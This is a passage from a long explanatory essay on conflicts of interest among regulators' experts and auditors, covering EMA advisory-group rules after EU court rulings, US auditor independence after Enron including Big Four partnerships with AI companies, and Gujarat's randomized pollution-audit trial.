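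The General Court had rejected D & A Pharma's complaint. It held that the drugs were not rivals, because AD04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop. It said the EMA's rules allowed the investigator to take part even if the drugs were rivals. It also thought the group's impartiality was safe because the members reached their conclusions collectively.

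The Court of Justice disagreed on all three points in March 2024, in a judgment available on BAILII. Doctors might switch a patient between the two drugs as symptoms changed, so the General Court should have considered whether the drugs could compete. A company that sponsors a trial of one drug may gain considerably if the EU refuses a rival, which creates a legitimate doubt about the impartiality of a trial investigator who helps to judge that rival. The same doubt applied to consultants on rival drugs. Reaching conclusions collectively does not cancel one member's influence on the discussion. Because the discussions are confidential, a company could not be expected to prove what an expert had said.

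Outsiders cannot study the conduct of an EMA advisory group's members the way researchers have studied FDA votes, so a court can only judge whether the group's membership gives reason to doubt its impartiality.

The Court of Justice accepted that the EMA could take the need for expertise into account, but said the agency could not relax its restrictions too far "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". The Court's two judgments are consistent if the deciding factor is how close the expert's tie to industry was. A possible shortage of experts justified admitting a professor whose employer had a small manufacturing unit, but not someone who was currently testing a competing drug.

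The court annulled the Hopveus refusal for a separate reason. D & A Pharma had asked the committee to consult the EMA's standing advisory group on psychiatry, and the agency had promised in its published guidelines to grant such requests, but the committee convened a new ad hoc group instead.

The judgment affected other drugs almost immediately. Three days before the ruling, the EMA's neurology group had given advice on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. The EMA annulled that advice, which delayed the drug's review, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024* (2024) revoked the refusal of Aplidin because an expert involved in developing a rival drug had taken part in the procedure. Almost six years after the original refusal, the Commission sent the application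 back to the EMA for reassessment from the point where the procedure had gone wrong. European Biotechnology reported that the General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs.

None of the judgments established that either drug worked or that any expert had been biased. In both cases the committee had given one negative opinion before it consulted the disputed experts.

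### Rival ties in rare diseases

In principle, a tie to a rival is as much of a conflict as a tie to the applicant, since an applicant's failure can be worth as much to a competitor as approval is to the applicant. But the studies of FDA votes did not find that advisers with ties to competitors were hostile to the drug under review, so the European rule against rival ties rests more on reasonable suspicion than on evidence of biased votes. Still, we can infer little from those studies about how someone running a trial of the only other drug for a disease would vote.

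The EMA's old argument about dilution is sound but incomplete. If 20 drugs treat a condition, refusing to approve another does little for each of them, but if only one does, that drug gets all the benefit. An expert's ties to rival companies therefore matter most in small markets. These are often markets for rare diseases, where experts without ties are hardest to find. Under its old rules, the EMA recognised the greater risk but did not restrict ordinary members of advisory groups, presumably because it needed them.

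Suppose Europe has 30 specialists in a rare disease, and five companies are each testing a drug with a different six of them as investigators. When one company applies for approval, a rule that excludes only the investigators on its own drug leaves 24 specialists, while a rule that excludes investigators on any drug for the disease leaves none. For a common disease with 3,000 specialists, the broader rule would still leave 2,700 even if each of the five companies used 60 investigators.

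The overlap is hard to avoid because rare diseases have few patients, and trials need many of the doctors who treat them. A legal commentary on Lexis+ predicted that the Hopveus judgment would cause difficulties in rare diseases for this reason. The patient organisation EFA (2025) warned that the few patient representatives who take part also risk exclusion, because they have advised companies on what patients need.

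The court cases may also give a skewed picture of which ties cause trouble. A company whose drug the Commission refuses has a strong reason to sue over experts with ties to its rivals, but it would hardly complain about an expert who was too friendly to it.

### The rules since May 2025

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consulted the public on new rules in late 2024 and received 35 responses. Its *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025) explains the changes. The agency dropped the concept of rival products, and an expert with a current interest in one drug must now stay out of work on any drug for the same condition. The exclusion covers the discussion as well as the final deliberations and vote. Ordinary trial investigators now face the same restrictions as principal investigators, and the three-year cooling-off periods for committee members now also apply to members of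 advisory groups.

Under these rules, the haematologist in the Aplidin case would probably be barred because of his work on competing drugs, but the oncologist would probably not. An expert who works for a research organisation is excluded only from that organisation's own products, unless he works in or with its manufacturing unit. Pharma Mar asked the EMA to extend this restriction to rival products, but the agency did not. The cooling-off period is also narrower than the restriction on current work, so an investigator whose trial of a rival drug ended last month can help to judge the applicant's drug.

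The EMA expected the new rules to have little or no effect on its main committees, because national regulators employ most of their members. It acknowledged that outside specialists might become harder to find, and said it might need to recruit doctors who treat a disease but have not tested drugs for it. Its summary of the consultation does not estimate how many experts the rules would exclude. The agency planned to monitor the effect in its annual reports on independence.

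Doctors who treat patients can judge whether a benefit is worth having, but may never have used a drug available only in trials. One patient organisation also doubted that they would be neutral. It said it knew of doctors who had opposed a company's drug after the company left them out of a trial, but still prescribed it to their own patients.

If every suitable expert has ties, the EMA can still call one as an expert witness. Several respondents welcomed this, but the European Society of Endocrinology warned that decisions could suffer if leading experts had no part in the later discussion. A witness can't correct a misunderstanding that arises after leaving the room. The advisory group could reduce this risk by sending the witness further questions in writing, since the policy allows written evidence.

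Some companies wanted the EMA to exclude experts for their opinions too. One complained that members of the neurology group reviewing lecanemab had publicly supported competing scientific theories. The agency refused, saying that excluding people for views they had already expressed would not respect freedom of speech and could go well beyond what impartiality requires. Under its rules, David Knopman's work on the aducanumab trial would have kept him off an advisory group on that drug, but his published criticism of the drug would not.

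## Auditor independence rules after Enron

Drug regulators try to find experts whom the company has not paid. A listed company always pays its own auditor, so audit law permits that conflict of interest and restricts the other ties between them.

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people who cannot see its books. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, questions management's estimates (such as how many customers won't pay their debts), and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. US securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts.

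The company pays its auditor because nobody else is well placed to. Its investors benefit from the audit, but there may be millions of them, they change daily, and each would prefer the others to pay. The company already holds the records, and it can raise money more cheaply if investors trust its accounts. But the managers whose work the auditor checks traditionally had a large say in hiring it, and could switch to another firm.

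### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and a month later it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts throughout. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

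The two firms also had close personal ties. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had worked at Andersen. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the company collapsed, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, disclosed an even larger fraud.

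Some of its ideas were decades old. PCAOB's *In the Arena* recounts how John Biegler, then head of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, urged that auditors of listed companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and submit to regular reviews. Other accountants resisted, and nothing like it was adopted until after Enron.

### The rules and their limits

The Act sets some of the limits itself, and the SEC's independence rule, Rule 2-01, sets the rest.

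| Subject | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Consulting for an audit client | Eight types of service banned at any price; the client's audit committee must approve other work in advance |
| Partners' time with one client | Five years for the lead and reviewing partners, then five years away; seven and two for other senior audit partners |
| Auditors who join the client in a senior finance job | One-year cooling-off period |
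| Choice of auditor | An audit committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor |
| Shares in the client | None for the firm or people close to the audit; no more than 5 percent for its other professional staff |
| Inspection | Every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years for others |

The banned services include keeping the client's books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets and running its internal audit. An audit firm that did this work would later have to check it. The ban also covers management, investment banking and legal services, which would put the auditor on the client's side. Firms can generally still give audit clients tax advice, and they can sell any of the banned services to companies they don't audit.

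These rules would have stopped much of Andersen's other work for Enron, but Andersen could still have collected its $25 million audit fee. The cooling-off period bars a firm from auditing a client if the client's finance chief worked on its audit in the year before the current audit began. It would not have kept Causey out of his job, because he had left Andersen about ten years earlier.

The audit committee consists of company directors who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. Because the committee chooses the auditor, it is harder for a finance chief to dismiss one who asks awkward questions. But the directors still owe their duties to the company, and they usually depend on its managers for information about how the audit is going.

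The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The SEC appoints the board's five members. Congress required exactly two of them to be current or former certified public accountants, to give the board some expertise while keeping accountants in the minority.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

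Independence in fact means that the auditor is impartial. Nobody can observe this directly, so the SEC also requires independence in appearance. Under Rule 2-01, an auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

Following the independence rules and being impartial are different things. An audit partner whose husband owns $200 of the client's shares is almost certainly impartial, but her firm has still broken the rules. Another partner may own no shares and have served on the audit for only two years, yet go easy on the client because losing it would damage his career.

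The Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), a case about whether the tax authorities could see an auditor's working papers. The Court said that the auditor's ultimate allegiance is to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public, in a passage that The Dig's *Auditor independence* reproduces. The SEC's *Promoting an Effective Auditor Independence Framework* adds that even the appearance of improper influence can undermine confidence in the accounts.

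A strict rule against owning shares in audit clients is easy to apply but produces many violations that probably don't matter. In January 2000 an outside investigator reported more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), mostly involving investments. PwC said that none had compromised an audit.

The SEC relaxed some of these rules in October 2020 (Mintz, 2022, *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence*), and the changes took effect in June 2021. They allowed auditors to keep certain loans, such as old student loans from a lender that their firm audits, and made it less likely that a minor tie to a client's sister company would count against an auditor's independence. When a US company is about to list, its auditor must now have met the SEC's own rules only for the latest financial year, and the less strict standards for private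 companies for earlier years.

### Consulting fees and the quality of audits

The ban on consulting is based on the assumption that an auditor who earns consulting fees will go easier on the client. Researchers became able to test this in 2001, when the SEC began requiring companies to publish their auditors' fees.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined 3,074 companies' filings from that year. In a 2002 article, they reported that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from management's estimates and that a statistical model can't explain. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating reported profits.

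Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew reworked the analysis the following year. After adjusting for each company's performance, they found no systematic evidence that consulting fees compromised auditors. Discretionary accruals are a poor measure because a fast-growing company may have unusual accruals for honest reasons and also buy a lot of consulting.

Going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive the next year, offer a more direct test of whether non-audit fees compromise auditors. Clients dislike these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied more than 1,100 financially distressed companies and found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to give the warning. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations outweighed the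 fees.

William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They used fee data from the large audit firms to compare companies that had restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial computer systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress banned. They did find a significant link with fees for unspecified services, and companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer restatements.

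The tax result may mean that auditors who advise on a client's taxes learn things that help them audit it, much as NIH reviewers were better at judging work close to their own. But well-run companies may simply buy more tax advice. None of these studies assigned fees at random, and all describe the period before the ban. They provide little evidence that the banned services generally corrupted auditors, though they can't rule out a few disastrous cases like Enron.

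The evidence that non-audit fees make auditors appear less independent is somewhat stronger. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees. In a 2005 study, Jagan Krishnan, Heibatollah Sami and Yinqi Zhang found that investors reacted less to the profits of companies that paid such fees, as though they trusted the figures less. A rule can therefore be worth having for its effect on confidence even if most auditors would have behaved well without it, though it would be an expensive way to reassure investors whose doubts were unfounded.

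### Changing the partner or the firm

Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit partners to rotate but lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Congress asked GAO to study whether firms should rotate too. GAO reported in 2003 that the average Fortune 1000 company had kept its auditor for 22 years. Most of the large audit firms and companies it surveyed thought the costs of forced rotation would exceed the benefits, and nearly all of the larger audit firms expected the first year's audit to cost them over 20 percent more. The audit firms had an interest in that answer because they stood to lose longstanding clients.

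Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that new auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year and charged about 16 percent less, then raised their fees. The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change. Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors became more cautious in their last three years, when they could not be reappointed.

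These results are compatible. Forced rotation reduces some bias, because an auditor who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the client, but it also brings in a new auditor who doesn't yet know the business.

In 2014 the European Union set a ten-year limit on how long a firm may audit the same company. Countries may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender. The PCAOB consulted on a similar rule in 2011, but the US House of Representatives voted to forbid it and the board dropped the idea.

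The evidence on changing only the partner is also mixed. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors required more corrections to clients' draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. In the United States, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used confidential PCAOB data and found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years, and little sign that a fresh partner helped. The Chinese study used an unusually direct measure, the auditor's changes to the accounts before publication, but the American study is better evidence about the rule Congress wrote.

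### What inspections find

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 they found that the auditor had not done so in 20 percent of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, down from 26 percent in 2023. A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, so the deficiency rate across all of these firms' audits is probably lower.

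The figures are weak evidence about independence, because an impartial auditor can still do too little work to support an opinion. The board lists independence breaches and unsupported opinions in different parts of its inspection reports, as PCAOB (2026) does for Deloitte.

Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, which gave researchers a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could inspect with those that it couldn't. The auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. This is some of the best evidence for any part of the Act, although countries that blocked inspectors may have differed from the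 others in ways that changed over time.

Audit regulators and audit firms draw on the same pool of experts, so the people best able to inspect a big firm are also people it would like to hire. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating by its staff on training exams.

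### Four firms for the largest companies

Eight large accounting firms dominated the market in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and Andersen's collapse left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. GAO reported in 2003 that the four audited over 78 percent of US listed companies, and that these clients accounted for 99 percent of all listed companies' sales. It found no evidence that competition had suffered by then.

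GAO reviewed concentration in the audit market again in 2008 and found that the Big Four audited 98 percent of the roughly 1,500 largest companies, but only 22 percent of the smallest, down from 44 percent in 2002. Among the large companies GAO surveyed, 82 percent said they had a choice of three or fewer auditors, and about 60 percent thought competition was insufficient. GAO nevertheless saw no need for immediate action, partly because none of the proposed remedies had wide support.

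A multinational needs an auditor with offices in dozens of countries, which limits smaller firms' ability to take on bigger clients. Sarbanes-Oxley may also have made it harder for small firms to stay in the market. DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left after the Act, though those that left tended to do poorer work than those that stayed.

The independence rules reduce the choice further, because each of the four large firms also sells consulting. Suppose each firm other than a company's present auditor has an even chance of being ineligible, for example because it designed the company's computer systems or sells the company's products. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the three other firms is eligible is (1/2)³, or one in eight. With seven other firms, as when there were eight large firms, it would be (1/2)⁷, or less than one in a hundred.

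A market this small also makes the rules harder to enforce. Andersen had stopped auditing public companies after its conviction in 2002. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it met their conditions. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said at the time that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

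Private equity may reduce the choice of auditor again. Funds have been buying stakes in accounting firms, mostly ones smaller than the Big Four. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant and a former EY partner, has said that such deals bring capital but raise concerns about quality, independence and choice, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that some firms decide, after a fund buys them, that auditing listed companies costs too much.

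### Partnerships with AI companies

Rule 2-01 forbids an auditor to have a direct business relationship with a client, except for ordinary purchases. For example, a firm can buy software from a company it audits, but it can't go into business with that company to sell the software to others.

EY audited the accounts of PeopleSoft, a business software company, while EY's consultants worked with the company to sell and install its products. In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because of this relationship.

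The Big Four now have similar arrangements with AI companies. PwC began reselling OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. In May 2026, KPMG agreed to build Anthropic's Claude models into the platform it uses for tax and consulting work. The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of that deal, which says Anthropic had also announced partnerships with Deloitte and PwC. If Anthropic's deals with KPMG, Deloitte and PwC count as direct business relationships, none of the three firms can audit Anthropic while its deal lasts.

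Before Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to list its shares, Francine McKenna, a former auditor who writes The Dig, inferred that EY was probably its auditor because the other three Big Four firms worked with the company. This inference is suggestive at best, because a firm can end a partnership or structure it to stay within the rules. But it does show how few choices of independent auditor a company has when it works with three of the four firms.

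Indirect ties are harder to judge. Hohl gave the Journal the example of an audit firm whose business partner isn't an audit client but relies on a company that is. A firm might help sell an AI model that runs on an audit client's cloud service, which would increase that client's revenue. AI companies buy from, invest in and sell to so many large technology companies that such ties must be common.

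### Who audits OpenAI

The Financial Times reported that Deloitte audits OpenAI. In November 2025 the newspaper asked who audited the company, and OpenAI declined to comment. A person close to OpenAI would say only that it had "an industry standard audit with one of the Big Four firms", according to *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*, Slashdot's summary of the article. A small San Francisco accountancy had prepared the OpenAI charity's tax return, which stated that an independent accountant had audited the charity's statements but apparently didn't make clear who.

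Later that month, *Is the SEC Quietly Preparing to Rewrite Big Four Auditor Independence?* (2025), an article from the accountant-training company MYCPE ONE, credited the Financial Times with revealing that the auditor was Deloitte. It offered no evidence of its own, so the claim depends entirely on the newspaper's reporting.

One company document, OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements*, supports it by showing that Deloitte's Irish firm signed the audit of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on July 15, 2025. Corporate groups often use the same audit network for the parent and its subsidiaries, but they don't have to, and the Irish audit covers only the Irish company.

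OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*), so the filing did not make its auditor public. A private company doesn't have to tell outsiders who audits it. Once it lists, investors can see the auditor's name and fees, and the SEC's rules on partnerships apply in full.

### The dispute over the SEC's review

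Hohl became chief accountant in July 2025 and soon questioned whether the rules suited a market full of technology partnerships. MYCPE ONE quotes him as saying they "may not be fit for purpose". In December he told the Journal that nothing was "in the works to loosen" them.

On May 7, 2026, he went further and said that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own independence rules, many of which it had borrowed from the accountants' professional body as a temporary measure over twenty years earlier. Some now conflicted with the SEC's rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The Journal reported the same day that the SEC would consider revising its own rules over the next year, starting with nonbinding guidance.

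Four weeks later Hohl denied that the SEC was trying to weaken the rules: "nothing could be further from the truth". *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl described a plan to publish the answers his staff had given to common questions over the past six years. He also said that directors of one company had told him the independence rules left it with no choice of auditor. They had asked him to look at the rules again because they considered auditor choice "an investor protection issue".

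After Hohl's remarks in May, McKenna called his December assurances "short-lived". She argues that regulators tighten the rules after each scandal and relax them when the big firms find something new to sell, and that AI is the latest excuse. She also notes that Hohl, PCAOB chairman Jim Logothetis, and the head of the body that sets US accounting standards are all retired EY partners. Hohl has said he advised private equity firms during his retirement.

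Their careers are a reason to look closely at their proposals, but don't show that the proposals are wrong. Few people understand audit regulation without having worked for a large firm. McKenna herself once handled independence compliance at PwC and worked as a consultant at KPMG.

Her most specific worry is that scrapping the PCAOB's rules would let firms sell aggressive tax schemes to companies they audit. Those rules bar auditors from charging listed clients contingent fees, such as a share of the tax saved. The SEC also bans contingent fees, so that protection would probably survive. But the SEC has no close equivalent to the PCAOB's separate rules on aggressive tax transactions and on tax work for executives who oversee a client's accounts. Whether rescinding the PCAOB's rules would weaken independence therefore depends largely on whether the SEC adopts those two.

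The argument about choice is also incomplete, because a company may have no eligible auditor as a result of other firms choosing to sell it consulting or to sell its products. Those firms could become eligible by giving up that work, but they may not want to, since tax and consulting can grow faster than auditing. In 2025, KPMG's tax and legal revenue rose almost 8 percent, to $9.3 billion, while its audit revenue rose 6 percent. Relaxing the rules would let the firms keep both kinds of business. Most people would consider the rules weaker as a result, even if companies gained from having more auditors to choose from.

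The SEC is setting up an enforcement group for auditors and Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, according to Mondaq. Slack-Jorgensen explains in *New PCAOB Ethics Standard Could Change Auditor Malpractice Cases* that a new PCAOB ethics standard will require auditors to document unresolved disagreements with colleagues from December 15, 2026. Such records should preserve disputes like the one over Carl Bass's objections at Andersen.

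But the PCAOB has become weaker. Congress came close to abolishing it in 2025, and its 2026 budget was smaller. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026) reported that the SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard in November. The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

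### How audit law differs from the FDA's rules

The FDA examines each adviser's ties before each meeting and can waive a conflict if it needs the adviser. Audit law mostly sets conditions for whole firms, and it has no general waiver for a company that can't find another auditor. If the SEC decides that an auditor was not independent, the company may have to pay a different firm to audit the same accounts again.

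Such strict rules are workable because accountants are much easier to replace than specialists in a rare disease. States license accountants after a standard exam and a period of supervised work, so the profession can train more as needed. An accountant who has never worked for a company can audit it competently, and her appointment as auditor gives her access to its records, whereas a scientist studying a new drug may have to negotiate with its maker for similar access.

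Licensing does not create more global audit firms, though. Congress required audit firms to rotate partners, whom a large firm can replace from its own staff, but did not require companies to rotate audit firms. Where few replacements are available, audit regulators have been about as reluctant as the FDA to require one.

A company's audit committee, rather than its managers, now chooses the auditor, but the company still pays the fee, and an audit firm that loses a large client loses millions of dollars a year. Sarbanes-Oxley did not change that incentive. Regulators in Gujarat tested an alternative in which someone other than the client assigns and pays the auditor.

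## Pollution auditors paid from a common fund in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009 the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, let a team of economists end both practices at about half the eligible factories in two industrial regions and compare those factories with the rest.

In 1995 farmers took the state to court for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to have outside audits as well as the state pollution board's inspections. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and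 chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But each new firm wanted the plant's business as much as the last one had. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants that kept hiring their own auditors during the experiment paid about $480 on average, while taking all the required samples at a textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The board distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

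### The trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the economists had picked at random. The auditor was paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit. Teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not which plants the colleges would visit. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for work, because the rules allowed them to audit only a more polluting class of plant.

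In the second year the economists also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

difference = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings.

Each auditor's score was based on the differences between the auditor's readings and the college's. These were averaged separately for water and air pollutants, and the score was the mean of the two averages, so an auditor whose readings all matched the college's scored zero. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Average pay stayed at $900.

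### What the second measurements showed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. This table compares the share of readings within the legal limit, based on Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| | According to the auditor | According to the college | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

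The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, auditors had reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found 59 percent. The auditors had put 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. A reading in that range shows a plant as compliant without making it look suspiciously clean. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 percent of plants in that range, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

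Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. A firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new system. The change in incentives in Gujarat altered the reports of the same firms, whereas researchers studying FDA votes could not easily tell whether money had changed advisers' judgement or companies had hired people who already agreed with them. The within-firm estimate is less precise when it also accounts for the colleges' readings, which cover far fewer plants.

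Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the cut was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the overall effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the economists capped the top 1 percent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

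Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10 percent of the board's responses to plants found at less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent of its responses to those above ten times the limit. Better information changed the plants' behaviour where the board was likely to act on it.

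Under either system, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year. Assigning an honest auditor does little good if the plant can avoid the audit. Duflo and colleagues nevertheless estimated, very tentatively, that the reform brought benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300.

### Which of the changes mattered

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could take the money and still write what the plant wanted. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with checks. And an assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to take all the samples. The trial supports the combination but is not evidence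 that paying auditors from a common fund would be enough on its own.

The accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which gives some idea of its effect. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually fell, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution despite the random assignment, central payment and repeat visits.

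However, the economists did not randomise the accuracy pay. At about the same time, they also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms working in the new system rose from 18 to 27. Either change could account for part of the jump.

There is also tentative evidence that repeat visits by themselves made reporting more accurate. Once the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors whose work had recently been checked reported more accurately at other old-system plants. Presumably these auditors realised that the colleges might check them there too.

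### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leadership approved the new system in 2012, but the system also needed the High Court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence who audits a plant. The trial's central fund came from money raised for the research, whereas in the permanent scheme, according to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed price.

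The board had also approved repeat visits, but in 2019 its officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending a second team to the plants. 3ie suggested that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this. Both 3ie and J-PAL have an interest in showing that the research changed policy, and 3ie's account of the missing checks is more credible because it goes against that interest.

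India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined reports on 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. Its chapter *Other important issues* found that the reports' air pollution readings did not match those from the board's own inspections. Only six reports calculated a site's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The chapter concluded that the purpose of the audits was "defeated", partly because the public could not see the reports.

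These findings don't show that random assignment failed. The chapter doesn't report whether the errors favoured the plants, and it has no comparison with audits from before 2015. The sites also included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the mostly textile plants in the trial. Repeat visits should catch such errors, but the board had little capacity for such visits. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

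### Assigned auditors elsewhere

Other Indian states were slower to change. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) ordered that medium-risk plants could skip routine inspections if they submitted an audit by someone the board had picked at random. But 3ie found in 2019 that the state had not changed its system in practice. Unlike Gujarat, Odisha had no profession of pollution auditors and no court order requiring them.

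In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules on environmental audits. They call for random assignment and bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. But they also refer to audits that a company assigns, so it is unclear how far companies can still choose their own auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require a central fund or repeat measurements.

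Debadityo Sinha, who leads climate and ecosystems work at the Indian organisation Vidhi Legal, warned in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) that the scheme would depend on the independence of the agency in charge of the auditors. In March 2026, the government gave that role to the National Productivity Council, a public body. By June, the council had not yet opened applications for auditors, according to its page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

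Italy has tried randomly assigning the auditors of town budgets, whom mayors used to appoint. Towns switched at different times from 2011, and *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* uses this variation to measure the effect. In the 2022 version, Vannutelli found that towns' finances improved after they switched, mainly because they raised more tax. The gains were larger where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors, and also where the auditors had more expertise.

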